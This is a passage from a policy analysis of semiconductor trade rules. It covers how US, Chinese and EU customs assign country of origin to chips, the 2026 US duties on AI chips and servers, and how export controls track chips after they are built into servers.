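Suppose AMD had such a package assembled in Malaysia. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could decide that it comes from the United States because the cores are the most important part. CBP has used similar reasoning for a radio module packaged in China, calling the American dies the "dominant component" and giving the module American origin. But this reasoning looks very much like the approach the court rejected in *Cyber Power*.

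CBP could also choose Malaysia, on the grounds that packaging there makes the processor functional. It rejected this argument for AMD's processors because it found that the dies kept their identity and predetermined use. The argument is reasonable if origin follows the step that makes a product functional. According to AMD, the cores depend on the I/O die for access to memory and external connections, so the processor can't work until packaging joins them.

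In *The country of origin of a IGBT module* (2026), US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) found that a power module containing Chinese dies was a product of the United Kingdom. The British company Dynex assembles this high-voltage switch from 24 transistor dies and 12 diode dies, all from China. Workers in the United Kingdom solder the dies to Japanese ceramic substrates, wire them, add a Chinese circuit board that coordinates the switching, and seal everything in a housing. CBP considered this work complex enough to make the United Kingdom the country of origin, so the module's declared origin does not show that it contains Chinese dies.

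The power module involves more assembly than an ordinary chip package, which may justify the different result. It is much less clear how CBP would treat an AI processor packaged with stacks of memory. If the processor die is made and packaged in Taiwan, Taiwan is the natural country of origin even if the memory is Korean. But if the die comes from an American plant and is packaged in Taiwan, CBP would have to decide whether the die or the assembly matters more.

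One solution would be to name several countries on the label. Brenner notes that importers often marked goods with more than one country of origin before the North American Free Trade Agreement, and she suggests that a stricter test might bring the practice back. This would serve the marking law's original purpose of letting buyers choose or refuse goods based on where they were made. CBP would still need a rule for choosing among the listed countries when it assesses duties.

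### China and the European Union

China also assigns a product to the country of its last substantial transformation, under the State Council's 2004 regulations on the origin of imports and exports (*中华人民共和国进出口货物原产地条例*). But its test for substantial transformation is more mechanical. Under the General Administration of Customs' *Provisions on the Standards for Substantial Changes in the Non-Preferential Rules* (2024), the main test is whether processing changes a product's four-digit tariff heading.

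Silicon wafers prepared for electronics fall under heading 3818, while integrated circuits fall under 8542, whether they are still on the wafer, cut into dies or packaged, so the heading changes when the circuits are made but not when they are packaged. The China Semiconductor Industry Association applied this distinction on 11 April 2025, when it advised importers to declare the location of the wafer plant for both packaged and unpackaged circuits, according to SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules, the China Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025). It also told them to have purchase-order documents ready for customs to check, according to SMM's *Urgent Notice on Determining Origin of Semiconductor Products* (2025).

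The notice was an industry association's advice on existing customs rules, although some reports presented it as a new rule. It still had immediate commercial effects because China had just raised tariffs on American goods. TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025) reports that American chip companies stopped quoting prices for new orders to China, and that importers had often relied on product labels to establish origin. In *China's New Chip Origin Rules Could Benefit Qualcomm, AMD* (2025), TrendForce expected American companies that use TSMC to avoid the tariffs, and Intel, Texas Instruments and others with plants in the United States to be subject to them.

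China applies a different rule to individual transistors and diodes. They appear on the General Administration of Customs' *适用制造或者加工工序及从价百分比标准的货物清单* (2018), a list of goods whose origin does not depend on a change of tariff heading. The list does not include integrated circuits. For transistors and diodes, the required steps are soldering and packaging, and the processing must add at least 30% of the product's value. ST's packaging in China, at 12%, would probably have fallen short.

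The European Union gives packaging a much larger role. It generally treats a product as originating where it last underwent substantial processing that made economic sense. For integrated circuits, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/2446* (2015) accepts either a change of tariff heading or the "assembly of semi-conductor products" as grounds for origin. Such assembly includes packaging dies or mounting them together. The regulation states that this is not a minimal operation, whereas CBP calls comparable work minor. The Trade Hub's *Electronic integrated circuits*, a guide to EU tariffs, still lists the same rule.

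The same chip can therefore have different origins in different markets. The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to an ordinary single-die integrated circuit.

| Wafer processing | Packaging | Origin in the United States | Origin in China | Origin in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | China | Taiwan | Taiwan | China |
| United States | Malaysia | United States | United States | Malaysia |
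| China | Malaysia | China | China | Malaysia |

The EU rule also gives a clearer answer for a package with several dies, since the country where they are mounted together can be the origin wherever the dies were made. China's heading test has the same difficulty as the American approach, because packaging does not change the heading and dies from two countries trace back to wafer plants in both.

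Importers have dealt with conflicting rules before. The company in the 1998 case wanted to use a single label for its chips. The label gave Japan as the origin for the United States and added, for the EU, that the circuit had been "diffused in the United States" (diffusion is a step in making circuits on a wafer). Customs objected only to the wording and would have accepted the label with "Made in" before "Japan". At that time, American officials considered where a chip was assembled, while the label gave European officials the place where the wafer was processed, but the American and European positions have since almost reversed.

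The table gives a chip's origin under the EU's general (non-preferential) rules, but the chip can have a different origin under a trade agreement. The Trade Hub lists agreements with South Korea and Singapore under which diffusion in those countries confers origin, even if the chip is assembled elsewhere. A chip diffused in South Korea and packaged in China could qualify as Korean for a reduced duty and still be Chinese under the general rules. US rules can also give one product two origins. Brenner cites an electric motor assembled in Mexico from Chinese parts, which was Mexican for labeling and Chinese for Section 301 duties.

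### What a country of origin leaves out

A correct country of origin doesn't reveal who designed a chip. An origin of "Japan" or "Taiwan" doesn't show that 3PEAK's engineers in China designed it. The country also doesn't identify the foundry or its owner. Under the American test, chips from SMIC, which the federal purchasing ban names, and chips from TSMC's plant in China would both be Chinese.

A chip's customs origin doesn't show where the chip is now or who is using it, and export controls depend on both. CBP's rulings cover types of product and don't list serial numbers, and reselling a chip in another country doesn't change where its circuits were made. BIS does not accept the customs test as a way around its rules.

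If somebody imported a Huawei Ascend 910B with a TSMC die into the United States, it would probably be a product of Taiwan by CBP's reasoning, even though TSMC's sales to Huawei are restricted.

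## How a chip is taxed once it is inside a product

Customs officers ask where a chip comes from only when it arrives as a separate article. When it arrives inside a washing machine, they classify the machine, assign it a country of origin and charge any duty on its price. The United States now makes an exception for a few AI chips, but this depends on how powerful the chip is and what the buyer will use it for, not on its origin.

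### What the import record contains

For each kind of article in a shipment, the importer declares a tariff heading, a country of origin, a quantity and a value. Washing machines go under heading 8450 and integrated circuits under 8542. The microcontroller on a washing machine's control board isn't declared separately, because it enters as part of the machine. Its cost is included in the machine's price, and its origin has no separate effect on the duty. The entry record normally doesn't show who made the chips inside, where they were made, how many there are or what they cost.

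CBP sometimes sees a list of a product's components. It had one for Dynex's power module, for example, and its officers can ask for one if they doubt a declared origin. But they use the list to decide where the whole product comes from, and don't charge duty on the parts separately.

### The 50% duty on Chinese chips

The main American duty on chips of Chinese origin applies to chips imported as separate articles. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade policy for the president, introduced it in 2018 under Section 301, the law at issue in the 3PEAK ruling. The rate was 25% until USTR raised it to 50% on 1 January 2025. The duty covers tariff headings 8541 (transistors, diodes and similar devices) and 8542 (integrated circuits).

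An American company that imports a loose $2 microcontroller to build control boards in Ohio owes $1 in duty if the chip's wafer comes from a Chinese foundry. If a factory in Thailand puts the same chip into a washing machine, and the machine counts as a product of Thailand, the importer does not owe that duty. If the factory is in China, the importer may owe a Section 301 duty on the machine as a Chinese washing machine, but the amount does not depend on where the chips inside it were made.

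This puts the company in Ohio at a disadvantage, since a competitor that builds its boards abroad pays no duty on the same chips. A manufacturer can avoid the duty either by giving up Chinese chips or by moving assembly out of the United States, and moving assembly doesn't require it to find out where its chips come from.

In December 2024 USTR opened an investigation into China's older-generation chips, and said it would also look at chips that arrive as components of other products. A year later it decided to impose a further duty on Chinese chips, but set the rate at 0% until June 2027. It has to announce the new rate at least 30 days before the increase. This duty also applies only to goods classified under the chip headings, so the increase won't affect a chip inside an appliance, even though the investigation considered such chips.

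### The January 2026 duty on certain AI chips

President Trump took a different approach in a proclamation of 14 January 2026. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* explains how importers should apply it. The duty is 25%, took effect on 15 January and covers goods from all countries. It applies to a logic chip (one that processes data, as opposed to storing it) or an article containing one, provided that the import falls under one of three subheadings:

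- 8471.50, for computer processing units, which can include complete servers
- 8471.80, for other units of computers
- 8473.30, for computer parts and accessories, which can include circuit boards carrying AI chips

The headings subject to this duty don't include 8542, for integrated circuits, so a processor that arrived loose would seem to avoid it. Under Section 301, by contrast, a chip avoids the duty by arriving inside another product. The difference matters little in practice, because companies usually ship the most powerful AI chips already mounted on boards.

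The chip must also fall within one of two ranges of total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. White & Case, a law firm, notes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that these measures come from US export controls. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). One range is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The other is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

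Nvidia lists the H200 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The same calculation with the makers' published specifications for other chips shows how narrow the ranges are.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within a range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
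| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No, above both |

The H100 and H200 have the same processing performance and differ in their memory. The B200, which is newer and much faster than either, is exempt from the duty. This coverage fits the purpose that White & Case infer better than it fits a general aim of protecting American chipmaking. The government was preparing to license the H200 and MI325X for sale to China after a security check in the United States, and Trump had said he wanted 25% of those sales. The duty is a way to collect that share when the chips arrive for the check.

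Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they later export, a refund called drawback, but CBP doesn't allow it for the chip duty. Companies can also bring goods into a foreign-trade zone, where they can process them before paying duty and sometimes pay the finished product's rate instead of the rate for its parts. CBP fixes the classification and duty status of covered articles when they enter the zone, so a company can't avoid the duty by building them into something else there.

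### Exemptions that depend on the buyer's plans

An import that meets the technical criteria still owes nothing if its intended use is one of seven that the government exempts. U.S. Customs and Border Protection lists them as follows:

- US data centres, defined as facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training, inference (running trained models), simulation or synthetic data
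- Repairs or replacements in the United States
- Research and development in the United States
- Startups in the United States, using the securities-law definition of an "emerging growth company", which allows annual revenue of more than $1 billion
- Consumer electronics outside data centres, including gaming, personal computers, workstations and cars
- Civil industrial uses outside data centres, such as factory robots
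- The US public sector

White & Case consider the duty unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the United States, but the definitions leave some gaps. Suppose a large bank imports H200 servers for its own 30-megawatt data centre. The site is too small for the data-centre exemption, the bank isn't a startup, and everyday banking work isn't research. Unless another exemption fits, the bank would owe the 25% duty.

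Every importer that uses the three subheadings has to declare whether the duty applies, even if it deals in ordinary computer parts, so it needs to know which logic chip is inside the article and how fast that chip and its memory are. This is much easier than finding out which foundry made a microcontroller, because an AI server's model number usually identifies its processors and their specifications are public. For the Section 232 duty, the importer doesn't need to know where the chip was made or packaged, but it still has to declare the server's country of origin for other purposes.

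The intended use is harder to establish. White & Case point out that the instructions don't specify how importers should prove it. In older programmes where the duty depends on use, such as one for farm machinery, CBP requires importers to keep and submit documents showing what happened to the goods. A data-centre operator importing its own servers could produce purchase contracts and an inventory, but a distributor may not know who will buy the stock it imports.

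CBP also has to accept the importer's claim about where a server will be used, because nobody can check this when the server crosses the border. If an importer claims the data-centre exemption and the server then goes to a buyer in another country, CBP can only discover this from later records or an inspection. The Super Micro indictment describes how someone might use dummy servers to fake a server's location.

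If the government ended the exemption for data centres and left the performance ranges as they are, most new AI servers would probably still enter the United States free of the duty. The exemption protects operators that buy H200s, but machines with B200s or Nvidia's later, faster chips are outside the ranges and wouldn't owe the duty anyway. The duty's small effect is nevertheless largely attributed to the exemptions. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, the data-centre exemption is why $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid.

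### Plans to tax more products

The idea of taxing chips inside other products predates the January proclamation. In September 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department was considering a duty on imported electronics equal to a percentage of the estimated value of their chips. The preliminary rate was 25%, or 15% for electronics from Japan and the European Union. The government hasn't adopted this plan.

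In August 2026 a wider duty was again under discussion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* summarises a Politico report based on eight unnamed sources. They said the administration was considering duties on products built with chips, and that the January exemptions for data centres, research, startups and consumer devices might not continue. Officials were also discussing a phase-in period, and the plan could still change substantially. The January proclamation was presented as the first phase, so a second wouldn't be a surprise.

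Four of the sources said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured letting each company import some chips duty-free, with the volume depending on how much it had committed to produce in the United States. Lutnick has publicly confirmed the general idea, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. He said that the government wanted a broad duty on semiconductors, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing.

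Such a quota would be hard to apply to finished products. A laptop might contain chips from ten companies, each with its own allowance, so the importer would have to know whose chips were inside and whether each company had any allowance left. Officials would also have to decide which company to count each chip against, since an Nvidia processor made by TSMC could count against either company's allowance. If they chose the foundry, many importers couldn't name it for their cheaper chips, as BIS's survey showed.

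A wider duty on servers could be expensive. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) cites a Computer and Communications Industry Association estimate that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association's members include large data-centre operators, which would pay the duty. An estimate this large presumably assumes a duty on far more than the H200 and MI325X.

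Stan reports that the Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026, and that the review was still unpublished in late August. On 26 November, Taiwan's economy ministry said that the United States had not put forward the wider Section 232 duty, according to 聯合新聞網's *美232半導體關稅*. The ministry follows this closely because semiconductors and other information technology make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States. It said that an investment agreement signed earlier in the year guaranteed Taiwan the most favourable treatment under any such duty. As of late November, then, the narrow January version was the only Section 232 duty on chips that the United States had adopted.

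### One server and three ways to calculate the duty

The choice of what to tax changes both the amount due and the information customs officers need. Suppose a company imports a server for $300,000, of which $240,000 is for the AI chips and $60,000 is for the chassis, power supplies, assembly and everything else. These figures are invented, and the table leaves out the January exemptions and performance ranges except where noted.

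| What the duty applies to | Duty on the server | What the importer must know | What the importer could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose chips only | $0 | That the article is a server and not a chip | Avoids the chip duty lawfully by importing the chips already installed |
| Chip content, at 25% | 25% × $240,000 = $60,000 | The value of the chips inside | $2,500 for every $10,000 of chip value it hides |
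| The whole article, at 25% | 25% × $300,000 = $75,000 | The server's price, and whether it contains a chip that the duty covers | All $75,000, by misidentifying the chip or falsely claiming an exempt use |

An importer can avoid a duty on loose chips without lying. If the AI chips were Chinese and arrived on their own, the 50% Section 301 duty would be $120,000. Assembling the server in a third country could remove that duty, as long as the finished server didn't count as Chinese.

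A duty on chip content removes this advantage if loose chips are taxed at the same rate. But it requires a separate value for the chips, which may not appear on any invoice and may have to be estimated. Even when the server builder has an invoice for the chips, the law has to specify which price counts. Suppose the designer paid its foundry, memory suppliers and packaging firms $40,000 for chips that it then sold for $240,000. A 25% duty would be $10,000 if based on manufacturing cost and $60,000 if based on the sale price.

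The law would also have to define chip content. An AI server contains network chips, ordinary processors and power controllers as well as AI chips, and an importer could save money by leaving some of them out of the declaration. An officer who opened the server could confirm that it contained eight H200s but not their price.

Taxing the whole article avoids the need to value the chips separately. The January duty appears to work this way, since CBP's guidance contains no instruction to split the value. An officer can check whether a server contains a covered chip from its model number, or by opening it if necessary, so a false claim about the chip is easier to detect than one about its use. But the importer owes either the full $75,000 or nothing, so a single false statement would save more money than it would under a duty on chip content.

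The importer can also lawfully reduce this duty by shipping the parts separately. If the boards with the AI chips arrive in one shipment and the chassis and power supplies in another, the 25% duty applies only to the boards. It falls to $60,000, and the importer saves $15,000 minus the cost of final assembly in the United States.

The differences are larger for cheap products. A $600 washing machine with $12 worth of chips would owe $3 under a 25% duty on chip content, and $150 under a 25% duty on the whole machine. To collect the $3, customs would need to value every chip on the control board. Importers have similarly had to declare the metal content of some goods, but a chip's value is harder to establish than the weight of steel.

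The importer does not need to know where the chips came from for any of these calculations if one rate applies to all of them. Origin would matter if rates differed by country. If the lower 15% rate in the 2025 plan applied to the server, the duty on its chip content would be $36,000, so a false claim of Japanese origin would save $24,000. That plan based the lower rate on where the electronics came from, and a rate based on the origin of each chip would be even harder to administer.

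### The November 2026 proposal

On 25 November 2026 USTR again relied on Section 301 to propose new duties, which depend almost entirely on where the finished product comes from. It had concluded that government policies in 14 economies lead them to manufacture more than market conditions justify. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, the proposal would help replace the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February. The main rates range from 15% for the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan to as much as 35% for Vietnam.

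Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) explains that, for most of the economies, these rates include the Section 301 duties that USTR imposed in July 2026 over forced labour. An importer who already pays the 10% forced-labour duty on a product from Bangladesh would pay another 8%, for a total of 18%. Most Chinese goods would face a combined rate of up to 20%, and USTR is considering 40% if talks with China fail. The older Section 301 duties on Chinese goods, which include the 50% on chips, would still apply on top of this.

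For the 13 economies other than China, the proposal exempts goods already subject to Section 232 duties, including semiconductors. 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*, adds that the exemptions cover information-technology devices whatever their use, so importers wouldn't need to prove anything about the buyer. According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, servers, smartphones, personal computers, storage and chips are exempt, but televisions, printers, headphones and game consoles are not. Importers would pay up to 10% more on technology from China.

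USTR had named semiconductors as one of the industries with too much capacity in China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. Yet chips from all of these except China would be exempt on the grounds that Section 232 covers them, even though the Section 232 duty now in force applies to almost none of them.

The same cheap chip could end up in products with very different duties. If both products came from Vietnam, a computer would be exempt, while the duty on a television could be up to 35% of its whole price. Neither importer would have to say anything about the chips inside.

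Wiley Rein stresses that the duties are only proposed and not yet in effect. USTR is taking written comments until 5 January 2027 and will begin hearings on 25 January. According to Mint, USTR must announce its final decision by 11 March, and duties generally begin within 30 days of such a decision, though this can take up to six months.

### Unimicron and the origin of circuit boards

When duties vary by country, importers have a reason to misstate a product's origin. The White House estimates that the United States loses $19 billion to $26 billion in duties each year on goods, mostly from China, that pass through third countries to avoid them, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan prosecutors search Unimicron in suspected China fraud case* (2026). The estimate comes from a government campaigning against the practice, and successful evasion is hard to count.

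Unimicron is a Taiwanese company that makes the printed circuit boards on which other firms mount chips. Prosecutors suspect that it brought boards made in China back to Taiwan and labelled them as Taiwanese. Tom's Hardware's *Key Nvidia and Intel supplier raided over alleged China origin fraud* reports that on 28 August 2026 prosecutors searched its headquarters and a factory, and questioned 14 employees as suspects and four other people as witnesses. They released the general manager of its circuit-board business on bail of NT$15 million, about $473,000. The suspected offences are false labelling and the use of forged documents. Unimicron said that it was cooperating and expected no material effect on its operations.

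Tom's Hardware also warned that relabelled goods could incur an extra 40% American duty. That penalty was part of the 2025 emergency tariffs, so it presumably ended when the Supreme Court struck them down. Ordinary penalties for a false customs declaration don't depend on those tariffs.

People in the industry told the Taiwanese weekly Business Today (2026), in *欣興遭搜索疑雲拆解*, that the case began with a tip-off and concerned boards from Unimicron's plant in Huangshi, central China, which went to Taiwan for further processing before export. According to 三立新聞網's *被問欣興洗產地標準*, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said a company may change a product's origin only if the product has undergone substantial transformation or at least 35% of its value has been added. The case may therefore depend on what workers in Taiwan did to the boards and how much value this added.

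Added value is usually the export price minus the cost of imported materials, divided by the export price. Suppose Taiwan exports a finished board for $100. If the unfinished board cost $60 when it arrived from China, Taiwan added 40% and the board passes. At $70, Taiwan added only 30% and the board fails. When one company owns both plants, it sets the price of the unfinished board itself, so investigators need to see production records and costs as well as the invoice.

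Some in the industry defended Unimicron to Business Today, saying it was moving work between its own factories, not buying cheap boards from a Chinese company to resell as Taiwanese. The magazine points out that common ownership doesn't affect origin. Yang Chien-hung (楊健弘), an academic at National Sun Yat-sen University, suggested a better defence, that the finished board might still be Taiwanese if workers in Taiwan had made the most valuable materials and the Chinese plant had done only simple assembly. Unimicron would need specific evidence that it made the boards this way.

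An officer couldn't settle any of this by looking at a finished board. Origin fraud is easier to prove when no work took place in the declared country. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China* describes a separate case, in which prosecutors allege that the defendants declared American-brand chips as "Made in Taiwan" although nobody had processed them there.

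US customs could still treat a board that passes Taiwan's test as Chinese. According to 聯合新聞網's *防杜洗產地 經濟部三面向並進*, Kung said that Taiwan's findings on transformation and added value hold only under Taiwanese law, and that US customs would apply its own standards to decide the origin of exports to the United States. CBP's substantial transformation test has no 35% threshold.

In late September, 聯合新聞網's *欣興利空後狂彈* still described the outcome of the Unimicron investigation as open. The allegations remain unproven.

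## How export controls follow a chip inside a server, and how chips are diverted

Customs officers tax a server as a whole product and pay little attention to the chips inside it. Under American export rules, however, a chip that needs an export licence on its own still needs one after a manufacturer builds it into a server, even if this happens in Malaysia and the server belongs to a Malaysian company. But BIS mostly has to rely on other people's records to learn where the server went, and these can be false or incomplete.

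### How the rules classify AI chips and servers

BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sort goods into numbered classes. An AI chip can fall under three kinds of entry, depending on what surrounds it:

- 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and also the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them in the package.
- 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, along with circuit boards and other computer parts that carry them.
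- The ".z" entries cover goods that belong to some other class but contain such chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 5A002.z and 5A992.z as examples.

The two .z examples come from the classes for products with encryption. Servers and network equipment often encrypt data, and the rules for encryption products are looser. Without the .z entries, an exporter could argue that a server with eight H100s was an encryption product and ship it under those rules.

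A chip's performance decides whether it belongs in 3A090. Since October 2023, the main threshold has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips with high performance relative to their area. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's class, its destination, its use and who owns the customer. An exporter might be free to sell a server to a Japanese bank but need a licence to sell the same server to the Tokyo branch of a Chinese bank.

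### When American rules cover a foreign-made product

The EAR apply to everything physically in the United States and to US-origin goods anywhere in the world. They can also apply to foreign-made goods because of what the goods contain or how they were made.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. Suppose a Korean company builds a $1 million machine for a destination with the 25% threshold, using American parts that would themselves need a licence to go there. The rule would bring the machine under the EAR if those parts were worth $300,000, but not if they were worth $200,000.

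This rule alone would miss many AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule covers them based on how they were made. A foreign-made chip above the performance threshold falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls it extremely challenging to exceed the thresholds without American technology, software and tools. If that is right, the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, wherever it is made.

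According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after a foreign company builds it into a board or server. For a server assembled in Malaysia around Taiwanese chips, CBP would ask whether assembly transformed the parts, but the answer doesn't affect BIS's control over the chips.

The rules also cover later sales. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to someone else within a foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence. Foreign resellers are liable because "the law follows the goods", a phrase Avellar and Grunewald quote from US government guidance. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but arresting someone abroad requires an indictment and an extradition.

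Nvidia and the server builders have a lighter duty once a distributor or reseller has sold the chips on. Avellar and Grunewald explain that these companies aren't responsible for a diversion unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that this was highly probable. If a transaction has a warning sign, the seller must ask questions and can't escape that duty by avoiding information. But tracing a chip that belongs to a foreign company requires that company's records, which American investigators may not get without help from its government.

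### Applied Materials and the customs test

In February 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments of ion implanters to SMIC, a Chinese foundry. Ion implanters are machines that add impurities to wafers during chipmaking. They aren't AI chips, but the case is the clearest example of how export origin differs from customs origin.

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how Applied Materials changed its production. The company had built the main modules of its machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some Chinese customers, it began planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would start a machine after SMIC ordered it, then ship the unfinished modules and the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea.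 Workers there would finish and test the modules and send them to SMIC.

Applied Materials made its last unlicensed direct shipment from Gloucester to SMIC on 21 September 2020. Four days later BIS told the company it needed a licence, and the day after that a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. From October the company also applied for licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but it worried that delays or refusals would lose it business to foreign competitors. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, its list of restricted companies. BIS counted 54 unlicensed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two attempts, worth about $126 million in all.

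According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Applied Materials believed that assembly and testing in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines, which made them foreign. They could then benefit from the *de minimis* rule, because the company calculated that their controlled American content was below the limit. The firm adds that Applied Materials relied heavily on the hours of labour in South Korea. CBP might well have accepted such evidence, since it gave weight to the weeks of skilled work in Italy when it decided the origin of ST's transistors.

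BIS rejected the first step, so it did not consider the second. It held that the equipment was of US origin throughout and that the further assembly and testing were "of no moment". The same machine could therefore have South Korean origin under customs rules and US origin under export controls. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. BIS noted that the penalty, twice the value of the goods, was the maximum the law allows.

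BIS was much less clear about what would make a product foreign. In a passage that Arnold & Porter (2026) quote, it reasoned that finishing an American item abroad doesn't make it foreign-made when the work involves "little or no foreign-origin parts" sent from outside the United States. BIS gave no percentage. Apart from an enclosure and an interface that went straight from Singapore to China, nearly all the foreign parts in these machines had passed through the company's stock in Massachusetts.

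ArentFox Schiff asks whether BIS would have decided differently if those foreign parts had gone directly to South Korea, and whether it matters which parts are foreign. It is also unclear how BIS would treat parts shipped from the United States for general stock rather than for a particular purchase order. A company that finishes American machines abroad with, say, 30% local parts can't tell from BIS's order whether the machines count as foreign.

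This gap matters less for AI servers than for chipmaking machines. The foreign direct product rule controls an advanced AI chip even if the chip and the server are both foreign-made, so an exporter gains little by arguing about where the server was assembled.

### What a foundry has to assume about its customers

A foundry can also break the rules by making a chip for the wrong customer, as TSMC appears to have done when Sophgo ordered the dies that ended up in Huawei's processors. BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but by January 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance threshold. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

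Foundries can't always resolve such doubts by studying the design. BIS notes that a contract may forbid them to analyse the customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The January 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that are easier to check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

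Under the rule, a foundry or packager has to presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a 3A090 data-centre chip. It then needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world. This presumption is deliberately broad and would catch many phone and laptop processors, so the rule provides ways to overcome it:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer meets the rule's criteria for an "authorized" one.
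- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved gives a similar attestation about the finished chip.

The transistor attestation is evidence about the chip, not the customer, so a front company could truthfully pass the test if its chip had few enough transistors. For a larger chip, the control relies on approval of the customer, which depends on whether BIS or the foundry has found out who really owns the designer.

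Whether the government was enforcing the foundry rule became a public dispute in August 2026, when John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote a letter demanding that it do so. He complained of "ambiguity" over whether TSMC could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster and National Law Review, the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate worldwide licensing scheme from the same month as the foundry rule.

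BIS tightened the foundry rule in November 2026. The amendment removes both attestation routes for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore, Brazil or any of a list of sensitive countries that includes China. These designers generally need to be approved or authorized. Tightening the rule only makes sense if BIS regards it as binding, but it doesn't show how actively BIS checks foundries.

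The change also affects companies with no obvious connection to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that advanced-chip designers from some countries, notably Israel, can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies will suffer, because they had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from designers in third countries quickly. According to the article, BIS aims to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in such countries.

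### Conditions for selling the H200 to China

BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to export chips as powerful as the H200 to China. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits, while the B200 exceeds both.

The exporter has to show that the sales won't leave American customers short of chips or foundry capacity. For each product, the total performance it sends to China can't exceed half of what it sends to American customers. If Nvidia had supplied 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 50,000 to China. An independent laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, and that test triggers the 25% duty. The Chinese buyer needs procedures for screening its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

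The laboratory test can confirm that a chip is an H200 and not something faster, but it can't show who will use the chip a year later. BIS depends on the Chinese buyer's own screening for that, and American officials will find this screening hard to check.

### The November 2026 rule

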